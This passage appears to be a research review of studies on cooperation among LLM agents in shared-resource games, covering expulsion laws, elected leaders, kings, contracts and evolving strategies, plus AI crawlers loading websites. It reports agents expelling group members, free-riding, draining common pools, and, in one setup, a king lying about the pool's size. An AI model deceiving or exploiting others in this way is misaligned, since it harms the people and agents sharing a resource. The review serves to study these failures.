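Extended reasoning raised the share of proposed laws that the agents approved from 24% to 62%, and it also raised their support for removals. All eleven successful groups had expelled someone. GPT-5.4 Mini, which had never proposed a removal without extended reasoning, proposed five with it, passed them all and succeeded in three of five runs. In the public goods game of Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, reasoning was associated with free-riding. In the fishery, it made groups more likely to avoid starvation, but they did so with fewer members.

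Groups with the treasury succeeded as often as groups with extended reasoning, but more of their agents survived. Ten of the eleven successful treasury groups kept all five members. Across all forty runs, an average of 1.4 agents were alive at the end with the treasury, compared with 0.8 with extended reasoning.

The treasury also helps to distinguish a shortage from a failure to cooperate. If the five agents take half the capacity each round, they fall 40.5 tons short over the whole game, but the treasury holds more than twice that. Everyone could therefore have lived, yet 29 of the 40 groups failed. The simulation did not distribute the treasury's fish automatically, so the agents had to pass a law to do it, and most such proposals lost the vote. In one run a support law passed but did not subtract the payments from the treasury, so the simulation cancelled them.

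The same reasoning applies to duress, where 95% of groups failed even though the lake could supply all five agents. Poor planning and a lack of agreement hurt these groups more than a shortage of fish. Crude greed was not the main problem either, since in each set of runs agents took more than the whole group's sustainable catch in at most about 1% of individual harvests.

Under fatal scarcity without a treasury, even five perfectly considerate agents can't live on 28 tons a round once the early surplus is gone. They have to decide who leaves. A vote against expelling anyone leads to the lake's collapse, but it may show loyalty to the others, so counting it as a failure to cooperate would be misleading.

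Rehm also gave one agent the power to pass laws without a vote. Success rose to 15%, not significantly higher than under majority rule. Although this agent did not need the others' support, it passed slightly fewer laws per run than the voting groups did.

### Elected leaders

A leader can also help without the power to make laws. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) added monthly elections to GovSim. Candidates proposed a plan for the month, the other agents voted, and the winner led the discussion after the harvest. Each agent still chose its own catch in private. The lake's capacity stayed at 100 tons, but the remaining stock was multiplied by a random factor between 1 and 3, so the safe catch was uncertain.

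The researchers gave each candidate an altruistic, prosocial, individualistic or competitive character. Voters mostly chose the altruistic and prosocial ones. Across all experiments, groups with elections caught 55.4% more fish and lasted 128.6% longer than groups without leaders. They caught 16.7% more fish and lasted 35.5% longer than groups with a permanent leader.

The comparison with permanent leaders needs some unpacking, because that average includes competitive leaders under whom the lake usually collapsed in the first month. These are the results for eight agents with instructions to be honest, showing the share of runs that lasted six months and the average total catch:

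| Model | No leader | Elected leader | Permanent prosocial leader | Permanent competitive leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0%, 118 tons | 63%, 179 tons | 90%, 221 tons | 0%, 101 tons |
| GPT-4.1 | 30%, 153 tons | 80%, 178 tons | 100%, 173 tons | 0%, 100 tons |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90%, 114 tons | 93%, 213 tons | 100%, 224 tons | 0%, 100 tons |

With all three models, a permanent prosocial leader did about as well as elections or better. Elections are more useful as protection against a bad leader, which matters if nobody knows the candidates' characters in advance. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, elections hardly changed survival but nearly doubled the catch.

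The comparison with leaderless groups has another weakness. In the groups of eight with elections, four agents were candidates with assigned characters, and the altruistic ones sometimes took almost nothing for themselves. The leaderless groups had no such members, so some of the benefit may come from having a few agents who take very little rather than from the vote. A group with the same four characters and no election would have been a better control.

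### One agent with power over the pool

Leaders in those elections could only persuade. Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, gave one agent real power over the resource. The game adapts an experiment that Ostrom and two colleagues had run with people. Four agents share a pool of $120, and whatever they leave doubles before the next round, up to $120. An agent's payoff in a round is

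(amount it takes)/3 + (amount left in the pool)/4

In the baseline, all four choose at once and may take up to $30 each. A boss has the same limit but moves last, after seeing what the others took. A king also moves last and may take everything that remains. In a final version, the king can lie to the others about how much the pool holds.

Compared with equal agents, the share of runs that lasted twelve rounds fell by 34.5% under a boss, 72.7% under a king and 87.3% under a king who could lie, averaged over eleven models. The averages conceal some sharp differences:

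| Model | Equal agents | Boss | King | King who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A selfish king has no good reason to empty the pool early. Suppose the other three take $15 each, which leaves $75. A king who takes it all earns 25 and ends the game. If he takes only $15, he earns 5 from that and another 15 from the $60 left in the pool. The pool then returns to $120, so he can earn 20 every round, or 240 over the whole game. Most of the kings therefore reduced their own earnings as well as their subjects'.

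Lack of knowledge doesn't fully explain this. GPT-4o-mini answered every test question about sustainable amounts correctly, but as king it took almost everything in the first round or two. The results barely changed when Borah repeated the GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini games with neutral labels to check whether the word "king" had prompted the models to act out a familiar role.

Human kings in the original experiment played a single round and took $18.16 on average. GPT-4o took $17.40 in its first round as king, and GPT-4o-mini took $72.60. None of the agents could talk to the king or punish him, though the subjects of real rulers can often do both. The experiment is good evidence about unchecked power, but it doesn't show how these models would behave under a ruler they could remove.

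### Contracts, mediators and repeated play

*CoopEval* compares several rules in the same set of games, which makes it easier to tell which rule works best. None of its four dilemmas has a shared stock, and the players are six versions of recent and older language models. On a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates, the average results were:

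| Rule added to the game | Average payoff | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Changing partners, with long records of past play | 0.23 | Not tested |
| Changing partners, with simpler records | 0.32 | Not tested |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| A mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The "after selection" column comes from a calculation in which models that earn more gradually replace those that earn less. Selection eliminated the little cooperation that existed without a rule, but made cooperation nearly universal under repetition, mediation and contracts.

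In this study's prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. A contract could require a lone defector to pay the cooperator 2. The defector would then keep 1 and the cooperator would get 2, so a player earns more by cooperating whatever the other does. A mediator makes moves for players who delegate to it. It could promise to cooperate if both delegate and to defect if only one does, so a player who delegates doesn't risk being exploited.

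As in Rehm's fishery, the agents wrote their own proposals and voted on them. In most of the games, at least one contract or mediator won everyone's approval 70–90% of the time. The results probably differ from those for the removal laws because a good contract in these games leaves every player better off than mutual defection, whereas an expelled voter loses everything.

Contracts also require someone to enforce the payments, and they only redistribute what the players have. In the fishery, four agents could pay the fifth to stop fishing only if they had savings or a treasury. At a capacity of 56 tons, their sustainable catch is 28 tons, and they need all of it themselves.

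## Hundreds of language-model strategies in large groups

The language-model groups so far had at most eight members, each of which had to query its model for every move. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, had the model write a complete strategy in advance as a computer program. The program then plays without further queries to the model, which makes groups of up to 256 practical.

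### Strategies as code

The researchers used three small models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, at low reasoning effort. In each request they named an attitude, using "collective", "altruistic", "benevolent" or "prosocial" for a collective strategy and "selfish", "self-interested", "individualistic" or "opportunistic" for a selfish one. The model described a strategy in words and then turned it into Python.

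After each round, a program learns how many of the others cooperated, but not which ones. It cannot punish a particular defector or build a reputation, and it cannot send messages.

The attitude words mostly worked as intended, except for "collective" itself. In the shared-resource game, that word led all three models to write strategies closer to their selfish ones than to their other collective ones.

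### Three games

The games last twenty rounds by default, and in each round a player either cooperates or defects. These are the payoffs per round in a group of n:

| | Public goods | Collective risk | Common resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cooperator gets | 2 × the share who cooperate | 2 if at least half cooperate, otherwise 0 | Stock/(2n) |
| A defector gets | The same plus 1 | The same plus 1 | Twice as much |
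| If all cooperate | 2 each | 2 each | 2 each |
| If all defect | 1 each | 1 each | 4 each once, then nothing |

In the collective risk game, the group does best when exactly half its members cooperate, because further contributions add nothing.

The common resource starts at its capacity k, which is 4n. If a share x of the players cooperate, the stock left after a harvest is

S′ = xS/2

and the stock at the start of the next round is

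S′ + 2S′(1 − S′/k)

If every player cooperates, half the stock remains and grows back to k, so the group can keep harvesting indefinitely. If only half the players cooperate, 0.25k remains and grows to 0.625k. After a second round like this, the stock is about 0.42k, and it keeps shrinking towards zero. A small stock roughly triples between harvests, so it can survive only if more than two-thirds of the players cooperate. If three-quarters cooperate, the stock settles at about 0.44k.

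Larger groups make defection more tempting. A player that defects once while everyone else cooperates throughout gains 2 immediately. In a group of four, the smaller stock then lowers its total payoff over the following rounds by about 0.7, but in a group of 64 by only about 0.03. In the public goods game, the contributor's own return also shrinks, to 0.03 for each unit in a group of 64. The group-size limit for learners in a changing environment arose in the same way.

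### When selfish strategies become more common

Welfare does not fall steadily as selfish strategies replace collective ones. Two programs by GPT-5.4 Mini show why. They are the closest to the average of its collective and selfish strategies in the public goods game.

The collective program cooperates in the first round, and afterwards whenever at least half the group cooperated in the previous round. The selfish program starts by defecting. It begins to cooperate after two rounds in which at least half the others cooperated, if the number of cooperators isn't falling. After two bad rounds in a row it defects permanently, and it always defects in the last round.

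In groups of four, the programs would earn these totals over twenty rounds:

| Group | Each collective program | Each selfish program |
|---|---|---|
| 4 collective | 40 | – |
| 3 collective, 1 selfish | 38.5 | 41.5 |
| 2 collective, 2 selfish | 37 | 40 |
| 1 collective, 3 selfish | 19.5 | 20.5 |
| 4 selfish | – | 20 |

Two collective programs are enough to get the selfish ones to cooperate by the third round. If there is only one, it stops cooperating after the first round, and the group's payoffs drop by almost half.

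The real groups mixed many different programs, and their results differed by model. Gemini's groups were the most robust, especially in the public goods game, because its selfish strategies were more likely to cooperate in the first round. Small groups of selfish Gemini strategies also managed the common resource well. In the collective risk game, no model's strategies averted the disaster in groups of 64 with a selfish majority.

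Nearly all the selfish strategies defected in the final round. This lowers the group's payoff in the public goods game but does no harm in the resource game, where any stock left at the end is worthless.

A February 2026 version of the study tested six models and used the term "exploitative" instead of "selfish". DeepSeek R1's groups did well in the public goods game even when every strategy was exploitative, while Claude Haiku 4.5's exploitative groups defected completely. GPT-5 Mini did very badly in the collective risk game in groups of 16 or more, partly because its strategies coordinated poorly. Some assumed a rota of contributors that no other player knew about, then defected to punish players who hadn't followed it.

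That version also concluded that newer models tend to produce worse outcomes when agents put their own gain first. This comparison makes some older models look better than they should. For example, Mistral 7B's collective and exploitative strategies were almost indistinguishable, so its groups avoided the worst results mainly because the model hardly responded to the instruction.

### Users who copy what earns more

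The programs' rules stay fixed throughout, but in the second part of the study simulated users can switch programs. Each user has a setup, made up of a model and an attitude, and draws a strategy that matches it. Users play in randomly formed groups and then compare payoffs. A user copies another's setup with a probability that rises with the payoff difference, much as in the Fermi rule.

Willis and colleagues scored the resulting welfare from 0% for the lowest possible group payoff to 100% for the highest:

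| | Public goods | Collective risk | Common resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of 4 | 65% | 57% | 91% |
| Groups of 64 | 4% | 23% | 15% |

The 23% is less than it seems, because a group of 64 in which nobody contributes scores about 24%. Scores are measured from the worst result in the collective risk game, where the group falls one contributor short and 31 players contribute for nothing.

GPT's two programs also help explain why small groups protect cooperation. Suppose 30% of users have the collective program. In random groups of four, cooperation starts for a collective user if at least one of the other three members has the collective program, but for a selfish user only if at least two do. Collective users therefore average about 31 points and selfish users about 25, even though the selfish program earns more in every mixed group. Collective users keep this advantage until they make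 up about 80% of the population.

In groups of 64, at least 32 members must be collective. When 30% of users are collective, fewer than one group in a thousand has that many, and one more collective member almost never brings a group to 32. Collective users then average about 19.6 points and selfish users about 20.6, so imitation removes the collective program.

The February version attributes the success of small groups in the resource game to group selection. Some small groups consist entirely of collective strategies by chance, and they do so well that many users copy them. However, luck in a few games can't be the main cause, because the results barely changed when every user played sixteen games per generation instead of four, which evens out lucky draws.

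Other settings, such as the strength of imitation, mattered more. With weaker imitation, welfare in groups of 64 rose to between 19% and 26%, which is still poor. In groups of four that shared a resource, only 12% of users ended up with a collective setup under stronger imitation, compared with 61% under weak imitation, yet welfare was higher, at 94% instead of 83%. Most users had switched to selfish Gemini strategies, which conserve the stock in small groups, so a selfish instruction does not necessarily lead to defection.

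The large-group result is more robust than the small-group result. The February version used other models and a different imitation rule, and welfare in groups of 64 was again between 5% and 20%. But in groups of four, welfare in the public goods game was only 20%, compared with 65% in the later version.

### Generations of agents

An earlier experiment gave more hopeful results for at least one model. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had twelve agents play a donation game in which the recipient got twice what the donor gave up. No two agents met twice, but donors could see how generous the recipient had been last time and how the recipient's partner had behaved before that. After twelve rounds, the richer half survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own.

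Over ten generations, donations grew among agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, shrank among those based on GPT-4o, and showed little reliable change among those based on Gemini 1.5 Flash. Only three of the five Claude runs succeeded. The first generation gave away an average of at least 50% of its resources in those three runs, and 44% and 47% in the two that failed. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that success depends on initial generosity passing a threshold, but five runs are too few to establish this.

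Letting agents give up resources to punish others helped groups of Claude agents and hurt groups of Gemini agents, which punished in 14% of encounters. All three models are now old, so their ranking is only of historical interest.

Donations might have grown without any selection, because new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors they learned from. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) included a control for this kind of effect. Its agents solved arithmetic problems, and a model rewrote the prompts of surviving agents to create replacements. When the market charged for each output token, accuracy fell from 37% to 10% in 25 rounds, although no agent learned anything or knew about the charge. When the researchers removed agents at random instead, accuracy rose from 38% to 67%. That rise was not statistically significant, but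 it suggests that rewriting alone could change a population substantially.

The number of groups matters as well as their size. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) studied a six-player collective risk game in which five newer models chose contributions round by round. If the group missed its target, everyone's savings were at risk. In such a group, the player who contributes least earns the most, even if that player's shortfall causes everyone to lose their savings.

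When the whole population was one group of six, simulated imitation therefore favoured Qwen3-235B, which usually paid its share for nine rounds and skipped the tenth. After imitation, groups facing a 90% risk of disaster met the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% if users had picked models at random. In a population of 30 that formed random groups of six, users could copy members of more successful groups. Imitation then favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which paid exactly its share, when the risk was moderate or high. The favoured model depended on which models were available to copy.

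Huynh and colleagues also describe a study by Celiktemel, Eichhorn and others in which prompts became selfish when individual agents competed but stayed prosocial when whole groups competed.

### A race to the bottom?

In the February version, Willis and colleagues warned that deploying autonomous agents "may trigger a race to the bottom". Their simulations support this for large, anonymous groups, but not for all deployments. In *CoopEval*, the same pressure to copy successful strategies raised cooperation once players had contracts, mediators or repeated play with the same partner.

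Results also look better in two-player games. *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method of having models write whole strategies, for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) applied it to four newer models. In populations of twelve with equal numbers of aggressive, cooperative and neutral agents, cooperative agents won most often for ten of the twelve combinations of model and prompt. Neutral agents narrowly came first in the other two.

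The advantage largely disappeared when two-thirds of the agents started out aggressive and 10% of moves went wrong. Aggressive agents then took over in 52–77% of runs, about as often as expected from their initial share alone. Zúñiga Bolívar notes that this appears to conflict with the results for hundreds of agents and suggests that population size or the selection rule may explain the difference. Group size is at least as plausible an explanation, because a player with one partner can respond directly to a defection.

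*Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies* also reports lasting cooperation among 50 GPT-4o agents. The agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma on networks, and their prompts evolved over 100 generations.

The large groups in Willis and colleagues' study had few of the things that help people cooperate. Small groups of language models that can talk often agree on limits, but these programs could not communicate, recognise each other or expel anyone. Each choice to contribute or harvest was all or nothing. The benefit of a contribution stayed at 2 regardless of group size, so each member's share shrank as the group grew. A public good that became more valuable with more users would weaken this effect.

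The starting population matters too. Users began evenly spread across setups, so half of them had asked for selfishness, which real users may rarely do. In the experiments of Huynh and colleagues, the basic prompt set no personal goal, and four of the five models contributed even when there was no risk to avert. When told that only its own payoff mattered, Claude Haiku 4.5 cut its contribution in the riskless game from 18 units to 0.3, but it still contributed its share when there was a risk.

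Larger models with more time to think might write better aggressive and cooperative strategies. In Zúñiga Bolívar's tests, having models criticise and rewrite their first drafts narrowed the gap between aggressive and cooperative payoffs, making aggression relatively more rewarding.

Agents that choose every move also have trouble in large groups. In an investment game in *CollabSim* (2026), larger groups moved towards private investment, apparently to avoid exploitation by defectors. Some of the difficulty is unrelated to selfishness. In a guessing game in *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026), players saw only how the whole group had done, and results got worse as groups grew, often more so for language models than for people. Some people helped by keeping the same guess throughout, so that fewer players had to adjust, but no language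 model did this.

### AI crawlers and small websites

AI companies' crawlers, programs that download web pages in bulk, already put pressure on a shared resource, the servers that human readers also use. Willis and colleagues cite a March 2025 status notice from SourceHut, a code-hosting service, titled "LLM Crawlers Continue to DDoS SourceHut". A DDoS (distributed denial of service) attack floods a site with requests from many machines.

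The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, attributes at least 65% of its most resource-consuming traffic to bots, although bots make only about 35% of page views (The Signpost, 2025). Its slides report a 50% rise in bandwidth use since January 2024, largely because of bots, which also visit its bug tracker and code-review pages. Small sites are less able to absorb such a load. Techdirt's *AI Crawlers Are Harming Wikimedia, Bringing Open Source Sites To Their Knees* (2025) describes open-source projects that have to pay for the extra bandwidth out of small budgets and spend staff time keeping crawlers out.

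This has the structure of a commons problem, because each company gains from the pages it copies while the site and its other visitors bear most of the burden. But it is not evidence that agents learned to defect. The figures measure the load on servers, not how any crawler's behaviour changed in response to reward. People choose how fast a crawler works and which pages it requests, and traffic can grow because more companies run crawlers. To show learned defection, researchers would need records of a crawler that limited its requests and then dropped the limit because doing so had been rewarded.

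The remedies under discussion also target companies. Wikimedia has made deals that charge for high-volume access, which *Mining the commons* compares to the enclosure of common land.
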